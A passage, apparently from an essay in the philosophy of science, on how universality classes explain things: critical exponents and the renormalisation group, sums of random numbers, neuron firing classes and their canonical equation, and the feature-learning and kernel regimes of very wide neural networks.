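where *β* is called a critical exponent. If *β* is 1/3, getting eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the difference. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids as fractions of their critical values, and they all fell on one curve. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces this plot, along with figures from 1971 that put *β* at 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon. Later experiments closer to the critical point gave about 0.33.

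A magnet has a critical temperature too. Below it the atoms line up in a regular pattern, and above it the pattern is gone. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek found that the magnetic order in manganese fluoride fades with an exponent of about 0.335. Each atom in this crystal tends to point one way or the opposite way along a single axis. In nickel the atoms can point in any direction, and the exponent is higher, about 0.38.

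Physicists calculate these exponents with the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and have less energy when they point the same way as their neighbours. The model can also represent a fluid, if "up" means a place with a molecule in it and "down" means an empty place. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, but we know its exponents well. The exponent *ν* describes how the range of correlations between spins grows near the critical temperature, and *η* describes how correlations weaken with distance at that temperature. *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) quotes *ν* = 0.629971 and *η* = 0.0362978 from a method based on mathematical consistency conditions, and simulations of finite grids give nearly the same values (0.62998 and 0.036284). In three dimensions *β* = *ν*(1 + *η*)/2, which comes to 0.326. On a two-dimensional grid *β* is 1/8.

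### Averaging over blocks

It isn't obvious why carbon dioxide should have an exponent that physicists worked out for spins on a grid. The main clue is that near the critical temperature the Ising model looks much the same at many scales. There are large patches of mostly up spins, which contain smaller patches of down spins, which contain still smaller patches of up spins. A fluid near its critical point has droplets inside bubbles inside droplets in the same way. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed a procedure that takes advantage of this:

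1. Divide the grid into blocks, say three spins wide, and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block does.
2. Shrink the picture, so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out which forces between the new spins would produce the patterns they now show.
4. Do the same again with the new spins.

This is the simplest form of the renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson developed into a general method in the early 1970s. Each round turns one set of forces into another, so repeated rounds trace a path through an abstract space in which every point is a possible system. At some points, called fixed points, the procedure leaves the forces unchanged. Two systems belong to the same universality class if their paths, starting from their critical temperatures, end at the same fixed point.

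If we add a weak force between spins that are not immediate neighbours, its effect on the path shrinks with every round, so the path still ends at the same fixed point. Batterman describes universality as this kind of stability. In theory, we could gradually change the forces in nickel into those in iron without changing the exponents.

The distance from the critical temperature, *t*, grows instead. In the three-dimensional Ising model, each round with blocks three spins wide multiplies *t* by about 5.72. It also multiplies the magnetisation (the surplus of spins pointing one way) by about 1.767, because taking a majority exaggerates a slight surplus. If the magnetisation is proportional to *t*ᵝ, then 5.72ᵝ must equal 1.767, so *β* is 0.326. The fixed point determines both multipliers, and the details of a system's own forces have little effect by the time the system gets close to it.

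According to Batterman, the number of dimensions does not fade, and neither does the symmetry of the order parameter, the quantity that measures how ordered the system is. Carbon dioxide and manganese fluoride are both three-dimensional, and both have an order parameter that is a single number, which can be positive or negative.

Batterman thinks we have to imagine infinitely large systems to find the fixed points, since we can repeat the procedure forever only if the correlations extend without limit. *Explaining universality* argues that the explanation itself need not involve such systems. More important for the classification, nobody has proved that carbon dioxide's path ends at the same fixed point as the Ising model's. Physicists have approximations, simulations and measurements that all suggest it does, but no theorem like Taylor's and no complete list of fixed points. So this classification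 is only partly derived.

A universality class could also be a dormitive virtue. If physicists grouped systems by their measured exponents, saying that two systems are in the same class would only repeat that their exponents match. To pass the independence test, physicists have to sort systems by dimension and symmetry.

Sorting by measured exponents and sorting by symmetry can disagree. Batterman gives an exponent of 0.359 for superfluid helium (liquid helium cold enough to flow without friction), and he places it in the same class as carbon dioxide because their values match within experimental error. But helium's order parameter behaves like a compass needle that can point anywhere in a plane, so its symmetry puts it in a different class. *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (2016) compares helium with a model whose spins turn in a plane. Another of helium's exponents, measured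 on a space shuttle, differs from simulations of that model by about eight standard deviations, and the 2016 calculations agreed better with the simulations. A classification based only on measured exponents could never conflict with a measurement like this.

### The same procedure with random numbers

We can carry out the whole procedure by hand for sums of random numbers. We start with a random number that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). We then add two independent copies and divide by √2, which brings the variance back to 1. Adding the copies is like forming a block, and dividing is like shrinking the picture.

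Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a number *X* with average 0 and variance 1, it is the average of *X*³. If *X* and *Y* are independent copies, the average of (*X* + *Y*)³ is twice the original skewness, because the mixed terms average to zero. Dividing the sum by √2 before cubing divides this average by 2√2, so each round divides the skewness by √2.

Excess kurtosis is the average of *X*⁴ minus 3, and is high when extreme values are common. The average of (*X* + *Y*)⁴ is twice the average of *X*⁴, plus 6 from the mixed terms. Dividing this by 4 and subtracting 3 leaves half the original excess kurtosis.

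Both quantities are zero for the bell curve. Here is what happens to two distributions that look nothing like it or each other: a coin toss that scores +1 or −1, and the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, shifted and scaled to have the same average and variance.

| Rounds | Copies added | Waiting time: skewness | Waiting time: excess kurtosis | Coin: excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
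| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.063 | 0.006 | −0.002 |

The coin starts with no skewness. By the central limit theorem, any distribution with a finite variance approaches the bell curve under this procedure, even though two numbers do not determine a whole distribution. The bell curve is a fixed point because the sum of two independent draws from it, divided by √2, has the same distribution. For similar reasons, some very wide neural networks behave alike regardless of the distribution their starting weights came from.

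The average corresponds to temperature. If it starts at 0.01 instead of 0, each round multiplies it by √2, and after enough rounds it dominates everything else. We have to set the average to exactly zero to reach the fixed point, just as we have to tune a fluid to its critical temperature.

Some distributions never reach the bell curve. If we stand a metre from an endless wall and shine a torch at it in a random direction, the position of the bright spot follows a Cauchy distribution. Very distant spots are so common that the variance is infinite, and skewness and kurtosis are undefined. If we add two independent copies and divide by √2, we get the same shape, but √2 times as wide. After ten rounds it is 32 times as wide and no closer to a bell curve. If we divide by 2 instead, the distribution doesn't change, so it is a fixed point of a slightly different procedure. Mathematicians have proved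 which shapes sums of this kind can converge to, so the classification here is fully derived.

### A fluid on a grid

Physicists often study fluids with models that barely resemble real fluids. In a lattice gas automaton, identical particles sit on a triangular grid, where each point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in one of the six directions. When particles meet and their momenta add to zero, they all turn by 60 degrees. Water molecules don't move this way, but if we average over thousands of particles, the model reproduces the parabolic flow of real fluids through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

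In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask why such a crude model should help explain anything. A natural answer is that it shares the right features with water. In both, particles affect only their near neighbours, collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, and no direction is special at large scales. The last feature matters a good deal, because an earlier model on a square grid also conserved momentum, but its large-scale flow depended on the directions of the grid lines.

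Batterman and Rice do not think it is enough to list these features. They want answers to three questions:

- Why does the behaviour require these features?
- Why are all the other details irrelevant?
- Why do very different fluids have these features in common?

Their answer to all of them is the renormalisation group. By showing that water and the lattice gas flow to the same fixed point, we learn that the shape of water molecules makes no difference, and we find out which features do. On this view, the explanation comes from the argument that the details are irrelevant, not from the model's likeness to water.

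### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Sharing a class is symmetrical, so if the lattice gas explains the flow of water because the two share a class, water should explain the lattice gas equally well. Lange (2015) objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a complicated real fluid.

McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that the aim was to explain why so many different systems flow alike, not to use the model to explain water. The lattice gas is just one more of those systems, and the explanation is the argument that their differences don't affect how they flow. This answers Lange, but it means that a minimal model explains nothing by itself, which McKenna accepts.

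Lange also suspects that Batterman and Rice have ended up with the sort of account they reject. They deny that models explain by sharing features with the systems they represent, but flowing to the same fixed point is a shared feature. According to McKenna, they were attacking only the narrower idea that a model explains because it is accurate in certain respects. We can learn that a model flows to a certain fixed point without learning in which respects it has to be accurate, and even this shared feature explains little until someone says how the procedure removes the details.

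The disagreement here is partly about labels. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, agrees with Lange that these explanations work by identifying what different systems have in common. Batterman grants that fluids and certain magnets share their dimension and symmetry, but he denies that citing these two features explains the exponents unless we also say why the exponents depend on them and on nothing else.

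Lange's third objection is that Batterman and Rice ask for too much, since a symmetry can explain a fluid's behaviour even if we can't say why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that until we know why the details are irrelevant, the match between model and fluid might be a coincidence, and we have no right to use the model to explain anything.

McKenna's answer works for the question about irrelevant details, but not for the question of why different fluids share their features. Water conserves momentum because its molecules do, whatever their shape, and we can leave other physicists to explain why molecules do. Ross made the same point about the periodic table when Scerri complained that nobody had derived the filling order of the subshells.

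### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, doubts that the renormalisation group can answer the three questions. In his view, it shows that the details are irrelevant, but not why. He draws an analogy with the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems to make no difference to consciousness although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. We can know this without knowing why. The procedure also doesn't explain why water has no preferred direction but some liquid crystals do. We have to look at the crystals' molecules to explain that, many of which are rod-shaped and tend to line up.

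Like Lange, he thinks we can do without the answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Their shape explains why they behave alike, and we don't have to know why colour is irrelevant or why such different things are all round. In his view, a model explains by correctly representing the features on which the behaviour depends, whether or not the dependence is causal. The renormalisation group is a tool for discovering those features.

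The rolling objects seem to favour Batterman and Rice when we ask a more specific question than whether they roll. Solid, uniform balls of every size and weight accelerate down a given slope at the same rate, if they don't slip and we ignore the air. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier ball, but a heavier ball is also harder to get moving and to set spinning, and these effects cancel exactly. "They are all solid balls" is a correct answer to why they keep pace, and it supports the right what-if claims (a hollow ball would fall behind). The cancellation adds an explanation of why weight and size make no difference.

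The case of the random numbers is similar. Skewness doesn't affect the final shape because adding two copies doubles it and rescaling divides it by 2√2. This looks like a reason why skewness doesn't matter, not just a finding that it doesn't. Povich admits in a footnote that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas. But he is right that knowing what the behaviour depends on is already some sort of explanation.

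Rice (2022) similarly argues in *Leveraging Distortions* that most explanations need only show *that* certain details are irrelevant. But to explain why a pattern holds across very different systems, he says, we have to show *why* those details are irrelevant.

### Do these explanations cite causes?

Some of the features that put a system in its class are causes by Woodward's standard. Batterman and Rice's second example is Ronald Fisher's model of why many species have about as many males as females. If males are rare, a son will on average leave more offspring than a daughter, so genes for having sons spread until the numbers even out. This works only if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son needed twice as much food, we would expect two daughters for every son. Povich imagines injecting the males of a population with something that speeds up their metabolism, generation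 after generation. The sex ratio would shift, so the equal resource needs are a cause of the equal numbers. He doesn't think this holds for the conservation of momentum, since it is hard to imagine an intervention that changes a law of nature.

A physicist can change the effective dimension of a magnet by growing it as a film only a few atoms thick, whereas we could not change the number of dimensions of space to see which soap-film junctions would result. Close to the critical temperature, the correlations extend much further than the film's thickness, so they can spread in only two dimensions. Batterman notes that such a film is in a different class from a solid block. If the spins in both can only point up or down, the exponent is 0.326 for the block and 1/8 for the film. The thickness of the sample therefore passes Woodward's test for a cause.

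The rest of the explanation is harder to classify. In a 2014 paper, Reutlinger argued that explanations by the renormalisation group are not causal, although he agreed that a system's Hamiltonian, the function that gives its energy, contains information about causes. The procedure turns one Hamiltonian into another. Neither is an event, and the first does not happen before the second, so the step between them can't be causal. Since these steps make the explanation succeed, he concluded that it is non-causal.

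Sullivan (2019), in *Universality Caused*, calls this a red herring. Leaving out details is never an event in the system we are describing. We can use the ideal gas law to explain why a sealed glass vessel burst, and the explanation is causal even though the law doesn't describe individual molecules. Similarly, each new Hamiltonian describes the same fluid on a coarser scale and keeps what Sullivan calls a "causal-tether" to it.

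Comparing several systems does not make an explanation independent of causes either, in Sullivan's view. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not close relatives, but both are blind and have similar fur and claws. We explain these similarities by the animals' similar habitats, which is a causal explanation that ignores most of each animal's history. Sullivan also points out that, unlike the explanation about the 23 strawberries, the explanation of the exponents would fail if the laws of physics were different.

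She is right that Reutlinger's argument fails, because it treats a fact about our descriptions as a fact about what they describe. But she sets out only to show that a causal reading remains open. Her moles are alike because similar causes acted on both, whereas carbon dioxide and manganese fluoride are alike despite the different forces in them, because averaging removes the difference. It does so for the same sort of arithmetical reason that adding random numbers removes skewness.

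Rice says that an explanation can contain some causal information and still be non-causal if the main features it cites are not causes. By this standard, whether an explanation is causal here depends on the question. If we ask why a thin film and a solid block have different exponents, the main feature is thickness, which we can change. But two materials with very different forces have the same exponent mainly because the procedure takes both sets of forces to the same fixed point, and we cannot change that without changing the forces.

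### One fluid or every fluid?

Batterman uses rainbows to separate two questions. One is why a particular rainbow has its spacing of colours, and the answer may mention the sizes of that day's raindrops. The other is why rainbows have the same spacing although raindrops differ. He argues that answering the first question for every rainbow might still not answer the second. Likewise, if a powerful enough computer calculated an exponent of 0.326 separately for xenon, carbon dioxide and water, we would have three correct results but not know why they matched. The same problem arose with Lange's two double pendulums.

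McKenna takes this to mean that minimal model explanations are mainly about the pattern, and about single fluids only as a by-product. That seems too modest for exponents. Suppose a student measures carbon dioxide alone and asks why the exponent is about 0.33 rather than 1/2, the value predicted by an older theory in which each molecule responds only to the average effect of the others. We can answer that the fluid is three-dimensional and its order parameter is a single number. This answer is about her fluid and identifies what would have changed the result. A full account of the forces between carbon dioxide molecules would add nothing, because the exponent doesn't depend on them.

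The answer does rely on the argument that those forces don't affect the exponent. Without it, the student would know two facts that carbon dioxide shares with many fluids she has never measured, but would have no reason to think these facts determine the exponent.

Belonging to the class leaves much about her fluid unexplained. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31 °C and water at 374 °C because water molecules attract one another more strongly. The size of the density difference at a given distance from the critical temperature also varies from fluid to fluid, since *t*ᵝ gives only how the difference scales with that distance. To explain these numbers, she has to go back to the molecules and the forces between them, the details that the renormalisation group removes.

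## Neurons: two firing patterns sorted by mathematical type

A neuron signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many neurons with very different molecular parts respond to a steady current in the same way, much as carbon dioxide and manganese fluoride share an exponent. For neurons, unlike those two materials, a theorem reduces a large family of models to a single equation. Researchers have also moved neurons from one class to another in the laboratory, so we can compare what the theorem explains with what the causes explain.

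### Hodgkin's classes

In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected steady currents into single nerve fibres from a crab. He reported the results in *The local electric changes associated with repetitive action in a non-medullated axon*. As Kamaleddin (2025) recounts in *Biophysical properties of the membrane influence spike initiation dynamics and neuronal excitability*, the fibres fell into three classes:

- In class I, firing can start at an arbitrarily low rate, which rises smoothly as the current increases.
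- In class II, firing starts at a definite rate. Below a certain current there are no repeated spikes, and just above it there are many per second.
- In class III, the fibre does not fire repeatedly. It typically produces one spike when the current comes on.

This is an observed classification, and it fails the independence test. If "class I" just means "able to fire slowly", then "it fires slowly because it is class I" is circular in the same way as the dormitive virtue explanation.

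Class I neurons have little in common besides their firing pattern. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, lists crustacean motor neurons, cells in the rat hippocampus and most neurons in the mammalian cortex as examples. Spikes depend on ion channels, pores in the cell's membrane that let particular charged atoms through. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of channel. Neuroscientists wanted to know why cells with such different channels fire in the same way.

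### Two ways to stop resting

During a spike, sodium channels open quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage across the membrane. Potassium channels open more slowly, letting potassium flow out, which brings the voltage back down. We can describe the neuron's state roughly with two numbers, the voltage and a slower "recovery" variable that represents the processes ending the spike. If we plot them against each other, the state is a point that travels once around a loop for each spike. In a resting neuron, the point stays at a stable equilibrium.

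A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system has as some quantity varies smoothly. Here the quantity is the current, and the change is from rest to repeated firing. After a slight nudge, a resting neuron returns to equilibrium either directly or through shrinking oscillations. Leaving aside special cases, the resting state can therefore end in two ways as the current rises.

If the return is direct, the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. When both points lie on the loop that the state follows during a spike, this is called a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle. Once the points are gone, the state keeps going round the loop but moves very slowly past the place where they were, so the spikes can be arbitrarily far apart in time.

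If the neuron's state spirals back to equilibrium after a small disturbance, firing begins through a Hopf bifurcation, in which the equilibrium remains but becomes unstable, so small oscillations around it grow instead of dying out. These oscillations already have a rhythm, so firing starts at a definite rate.

In *Ermentrout-Kopell canonical model*, Ermentrout (2008) recalls that he and John Rinzel matched the first of these bifurcations to class I and the Hopf bifurcation to class II. Class III involves no bifurcation. In *Biophysical Basis for Three Distinct Dynamical Mechanisms of Action Potential Initiation*, Prescott, De Koninck and Sejnowski (2008) show with a model that a sudden current moves the equilibrium but leaves it stable. The state may then have to go once around the loop to reach the new equilibrium, which produces a single spike.

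We can therefore identify a class without watching the neuron fire. An experimenter can hold the membrane at a series of voltages and measure the current at each one after the slow channels have responded. In the model, raising the voltage makes the net current more inward over a range near the threshold in class I, but always makes it more outward in the other two classes. So a classification based on these currents can pass the independence test.

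### One equation for many neurons

In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models with a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle reduce to the same equation near the bifurcation. *Canonical models in mathematical neuroscience*, by Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich, describes this as a general strategy for studying a family of models by converting every member to one simpler "canonical" model.

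Ross explains that modellers usually begin by grouping the many variables of a detailed model by speed and effect on the voltage. Some variables settle so quickly that modellers can replace them with their settled values, which leaves the voltage and the recovery variable.

Now let *x* be the state's position along the loop, measured from the point where the two equilibria meet. The speed along the loop is lowest there, and close to its lowest point almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola. With suitable units,

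d*x*/d*t* = *x*² + *I*,

where *I* is the amount by which the current exceeds the threshold. To turn the line into a circle, we substitute *x* = tan(*θ*/2) and get the canonical equation

d*θ*/d*t* = (1 − cos *θ*) + (1 + cos *θ*)*I*.

The neuron spikes when *θ* = π, halfway round the circle from the resting region at *θ* = 0. At the spike, cos *θ* is −1, so the speed is 2 whatever the current. At *θ* = 0, cos *θ* is 1, so the speed is 2*I*. If *I* is negative, the state moves backwards at *θ* = 0 and forwards at *θ* = π, so it must stand still at two points in between. One is the resting state and the other is the threshold. A push past the threshold sends the state all the way round.

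If *I* is positive, we can find the time between spikes by adding up how long *x* takes to go from minus infinity to plus infinity. The answer is π/√*I*, so the firing rate is

√*I*/π.

For *I* = 0.01, the time between spikes is 31.4 units, and the state spends about 29.4 of them in the half of the circle nearest to rest. For *I* = 0.04, the time between spikes is 15.7 units. Quadrupling the amount by which the current exceeds the threshold doubles the firing rate.

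The channels still affect how fast a neuron fires. Before we choose convenient units, the equation is d*x*/d*t* = *ax*² + *bI*, and the rate is √(*abI*)/π. The channels determine *a* and *b*, so two class I neurons may fire at quite different rates when both are one picoampere above threshold. But close to the threshold, both double their rate when the excess current quadruples. Similarly, fluids share an exponent, but the size of the density difference varies from one fluid to another.

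The parabola shows why the details can be ignored, but it describes only a small part of the loop. Ermentrout notes that a rigorous proof takes much more work because the bifurcation involves the whole loop.

### Does every variable need a part to match?

Ross argues that this reduction explains why neurons with different ion channels behave alike. Describing the channels of one cell in a rat's hippocampus could explain why it fires slowly, but that description would not fit a crab's motor neuron. To explain what the two cells share, we need to know why we can ignore their differences. She sees this as a minimal model explanation of the kind Batterman defends for fluids. She concedes that the canonical equation alone might only describe the firing, and says the explanation also needs the steps from the detailed models to that equation.

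Her opponents are David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who claimed in 2011 that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. They require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to a mechanism's components, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the components. They add that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes.

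Craver had given reasons for such a requirement in *When mechanistic models explain*. Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicts where the planets will appear but does not explain why they move. Hodgkin denied that the equations he published with Andrew Huxley in 1952 explained the spike, although they predicted a great deal about it. Craver argues that a model that only relates inputs to outputs is a black box, and that someone who knows the mechanism can also say when that relation would fail and how to change it.

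The canonical equation has only two quantities that could correspond to anything in a neuron, *I* and *θ*. *I* fails the requirement because it is an input, not a part. Ross says that *θ* fails too, because it represents the overall behaviour of the neuron. This seems a little hasty, since the requirement allows for properties of parts, and near the threshold *θ* largely tracks the voltage across the membrane, which is a property of a part. Kaplan has also written that a model needs only one variable that matches a part and one dependency that matches a causal relation. The canonical equation might meet that standard, and if it does, Kaplan and Craver cannot use the requirement to dismiss it.

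The claim about detail is less convincing. Adding a particular calcium channel to the equation may give us a better account of one neuron, but the equation then no longer applies to neurons without that channel. Kaplan and Craver could reasonably reply that the channel is not *relevant* detail when we are explaining a shared pattern. But then we need a way to find out which details are irrelevant, and Ross thinks the reduction provides one.

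Her account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why neurons with such different channels have the same bifurcation. The theorem starts with models that already have that bifurcation and explains why they all follow the square-root rule. Ross thinks the neurons' mechanisms differ too much to explain the behaviour they share. But Prescott and colleagues found something causal that the mechanisms could have in common.

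### Moving a neuron to another class

Prescott and colleagues recorded from neurons in slices of rat spinal cord and found all three classes. They traced the differences to slow currents that flow at voltages just below the threshold.

If the net slow current there is inward or close to zero, nothing opposes the fast sodium current, so the voltage can drift slowly up to the threshold and the neuron can fire slowly. If the slow current is outward, the voltage has to rise fast enough to start a spike before the outward current reaches full strength. Such a neuron, called class II, can fire only quickly or not at all. In a class III neuron, a stronger outward current prevents repeated firing, and only the sudden start of a stimulus can trigger a spike.

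To test this, they blocked the currents with drugs. Blocking an inward calcium current moved class I neurons to class II, and blocking an outward potassium current moved class III neurons to class II. The second drug also affects a brief potassium current that they were not studying, so they tried to minimise that current's influence by adjusting the voltage before each test.

In a model, one can change a single current and nothing else. When they added a slow inward current to a model on the border between classes I and II, it moved into class I. An outward current moved it into class II or, if large enough, mostly into class III. The model also correctly predicted a result they had not used to build it, that spikes would vary more in size in class III neurons than in class I neurons under a fluctuating current.

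Other work also connects potassium currents to class. Kamaleddin cites studies in which blocking the Kv1 family of potassium channels moved neurons from class III to class II or even class I. Frances Skinner (2013), in *Moving beyond Type I and Type II neuron types*, describes research on pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, which seem to switch from class I to class II when experimenters imitate the conditions of a living brain. Models suggest that the M-type potassium current is responsible.

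A potassium current can also push a neuron towards class I. When Prescott and colleagues added one that shuts off as the voltage approaches the threshold, it produced class I firing, because losing an outward current has much the same effect as gaining an inward one. Strengthening the fast inward current or weakening the slow outward one also moved the model towards class I. All these changes have a similar effect on the balance of currents near the threshold.

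### A cause or a summary of causes?

These experiments changed a current, and the neuron's class changed with it. Because nobody changed the class directly, the experiments don't show that the class causes the way the neuron fires, though by Woodward's test they might seem to.

Whether the class is a cause depends on what we mean by it. If we mean Hodgkin's firing pattern, changing the class is the same thing as changing how the neuron fires. If we mean the type of bifurcation, slow firing near the threshold follows mathematically from a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle. Nobody could give a neuron that bifurcation and prevent its model from allowing slow firing, just as nobody could remove the right bridge from Königsberg and prevent the new layout from allowing the walk.

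The balance of currents is a better candidate for a cause, because charge flows across the membrane before each spike and affects when the voltage reaches the threshold. So the class seems to be quite an informative summary of causes. If a neuron is class I, we can infer that no slow outward current holds the voltage back just below the threshold. We cannot infer which channels are responsible, and someone who wants to alter the neuron's firing with a drug needs to know that. Lemeire requires that a kind have a single cause for the property we want to explain. Class I fits this requirement well if we count the balance of currents as the cause, but poorly if we count the channels.

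This answers Ross's claim that the mechanisms have too little in common, but it doesn't make the theorem redundant. The balance of currents explains why a neuron can fire slowly, but we need the parabola to explain why quadrupling the excess current only doubles the firing rate. Small changes to the channels alter *a* and *b* without changing this square-root relationship.

Neuroscientists do not always separate the two contributions. Horacio Rotstein, who reviewed Skinner's article, called the analysis of bifurcations a mechanistic explanation because it describes what causes the neuron's behaviour, and Skinner agreed. They use "mechanistic" more loosely than Kaplan and Craver do, since a bifurcation is not a part or an activity of a cell.

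### Beyond the two types

Skinner thinks the distinction between classes I and II has been very useful, but she also thinks researchers sometimes try too hard to fit the biology to the theory. One of her reasons is that a model's class is usually clear, while a real neuron's class depends on how finely experimenters vary the current and how long they apply it.

Under the square-root rule, a class I neuron that fires ten times a second at 4 picoamperes above its threshold fires once a second at only 0.04 picoamperes above it. If we raise the current in steps of 5 picoamperes, we will probably miss the slow rates, and the firing rate will seem to jump from zero, as in class II. Prescott and colleagues applied each current for 900 milliseconds when they classified their neurons, so two spikes a second apart could not both have appeared.

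Skinner also warns against assigning a class to a whole type of cell. Fast-spiking inhibitory neurons belong to class II in one part of the rat's cortex, but similar cells in the hippocampus may belong to class I. The class also does not matter for every purpose. In experiments by Tateno and Robinson that she cites, both classes fired about equally reliably when the researchers varied the relative timing of excitatory and inhibitory inputs.

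Rotstein pointed out that a saddle-node bifurcation can happen away from the loop that the state follows during a spike. The state then never passes slowly through the place where the equilibria were, and firing can start at a nonzero rate, as in class II. Also, in models with three or more variables, a neuron with a Hopf bifurcation can fire arbitrarily slowly. So the firing pattern does not determine the type of bifurcation, and the canonical equation may not apply to every neuron that Hodgkin would have put in class I.

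Class II may also need subdividing. *A Balance Equation Determines a Switch in Neuronal Excitability* identifies a physiologically distinct subtype in which the neuron has two stable states. The border between class II and class III is also not sharp, since a class II neuron in Prescott and colleagues' model produces a single spike over a narrow range of weak currents.

A single neuron can belong to more than one class at a time. According to Kamaleddin, the cell body tends to fire repeatedly under a steady current, while the axon, the long fibre that carries spikes away from it, fires only briefly. The two have different channels, so strictly speaking a class belongs to a region of membrane under particular conditions, not to the whole cell.

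## Very wide neural networks: which ones can learn features

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each of its hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output. In some very wide networks, training gives the hidden units useful responses, such as different responses to the names of cities and the names of states. In others, the hidden units keep almost exactly the random responses they started with, but the network still learns to fit its training examples. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that these are the only two possibilities for a large family of networks. This classification is derived, like the list of soap-film junctions, but an engineer chooses the class by setting a few numbers before training.

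### Three sets of exponents

Yang and Hu's theorem is about fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The weights start out random. An engineer has to decide how large they should be at first and how far each training step should move them, which depends on a number called the learning rate. Good choices depend on the width *n*, since a unit that adds up 10,000 inputs tends to get a larger total than one that adds up 100. Yang and Hu describe the choices with exponents:

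- *a*: each weight is a trainable number multiplied by *n*⁻ᵃ.
- *b*: the trainable numbers start out with a typical size of *n*⁻ᵇ.
- *c*: the learning rate is proportional to *n*⁻ᶜ.

Each layer has its own *a* and *b*, and all layers share one *c*. The starting weights depend only on *a* + *b*, but *a* also affects how much a training step changes them, so in effect each layer can have its own learning rate.

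Take a network with one hidden layer, and call its two layers of weights 1 and 2. The first training step moves each hidden unit by about *n*⁻ʳ, where

*r* = 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₂ + *c*.

The sum *a*₂ + *b*₂ appears because a step moves a hidden unit in proportion to the weight that connects it to the output. Here are three ways to scale such a network:

| | Kernel scaling | Halfway | Feature-learning scaling |
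|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁, *b*₁ | 0, 0 | −1/4, 1/4 | −1/2, 1/2 |
| *a*₂, *b*₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Movement of a hidden unit at width 10,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Movement at width 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/32 | 1 |

The movements are approximate. Hidden units start with values of around 1, so at width 10,000, kernel scaling changes each one by about one per cent. But the output still changes substantially. Each unit's weight to the output is about 1/100, so its movement changes the output by about 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000. Training moves every unit in the direction that helps, so the 10,000 contributions add up to about 1. Under feature-learning scaling, the weights to the output are only about 1/10,000, but each unit moves by about 1, so the output again changes by about 1.

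### Why there is no third class

Yang and Hu call a scaling stable if the hidden units and the output stay within bounds as the width grows. They call it trivial if training does not change the output in the limit of infinite width. In their sense, a network learns features if training can change the units in its last hidden layer by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width grows.

They define the other class, the kernel regime, by how the network's output changes during training. A kernel is a measure of how similar two inputs are. A training step on one example changes the output for any other input in proportion to the error on that example and to the similarity between the two inputs. The kernel is fixed from the start, so the network learns no new similarities between inputs.

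Yang and Hu prove that a stable, non-trivial network either learns features or is in the kernel regime, but never both. This isn't true by definition, because they don't define the kernel regime as the absence of feature learning.

The proof depends on *r*, which has a longer formula for deeper networks. If *r* is negative, the values of the hidden units grow without limit as the width increases, so the scaling is not stable. If *r* is zero, the network learns features. If *r* is positive, each unit moves less and less as the width increases. A unit's smooth response curve is almost straight over a tiny range, so doubling the learning rate doubles the change in the output, as the kernel rule requires. When a unit moves by about 1, the bend in the curve affects the output. The function tanh, for example, levels off at −1 and 1, so the changes can't keep doubling.

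In the limit, the halfway scaling is also in the kernel regime rather than forming a third class, because its units move less as the network gets wider. This movement shrinks more slowly, so the network needs about 100 million units to reduce it to 1/100.

The proof assumes that the units' response is either tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some such assumption is necessary, because a network with one hidden layer and a linear response both learns features and follows the kernel rule if we train only the first layer. The number of training steps must also stay fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu assumed the simplest training method, but Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, found the same division for more elaborate methods such as Adam, if we no longer require the kernel rule to be proportional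 to the error.

Theorists discovered the kernel limit first, and it seemed a poor guide to real networks because real networks learn features. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can also learn features.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu compared the two classes on tasks that need good features. In the first, a network learns to predict a word from the words around it, and the values of its hidden units then serve as a list of numbers that represents each word. To answer "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?", one takes the numbers for "man", subtracts those for "woman", adds those for "queen", and looks for the word that matches best. These are the percentages of correct answers after training on two collections of Wikipedia text:

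| | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, feature learning | Infinite width, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| Larger collection | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

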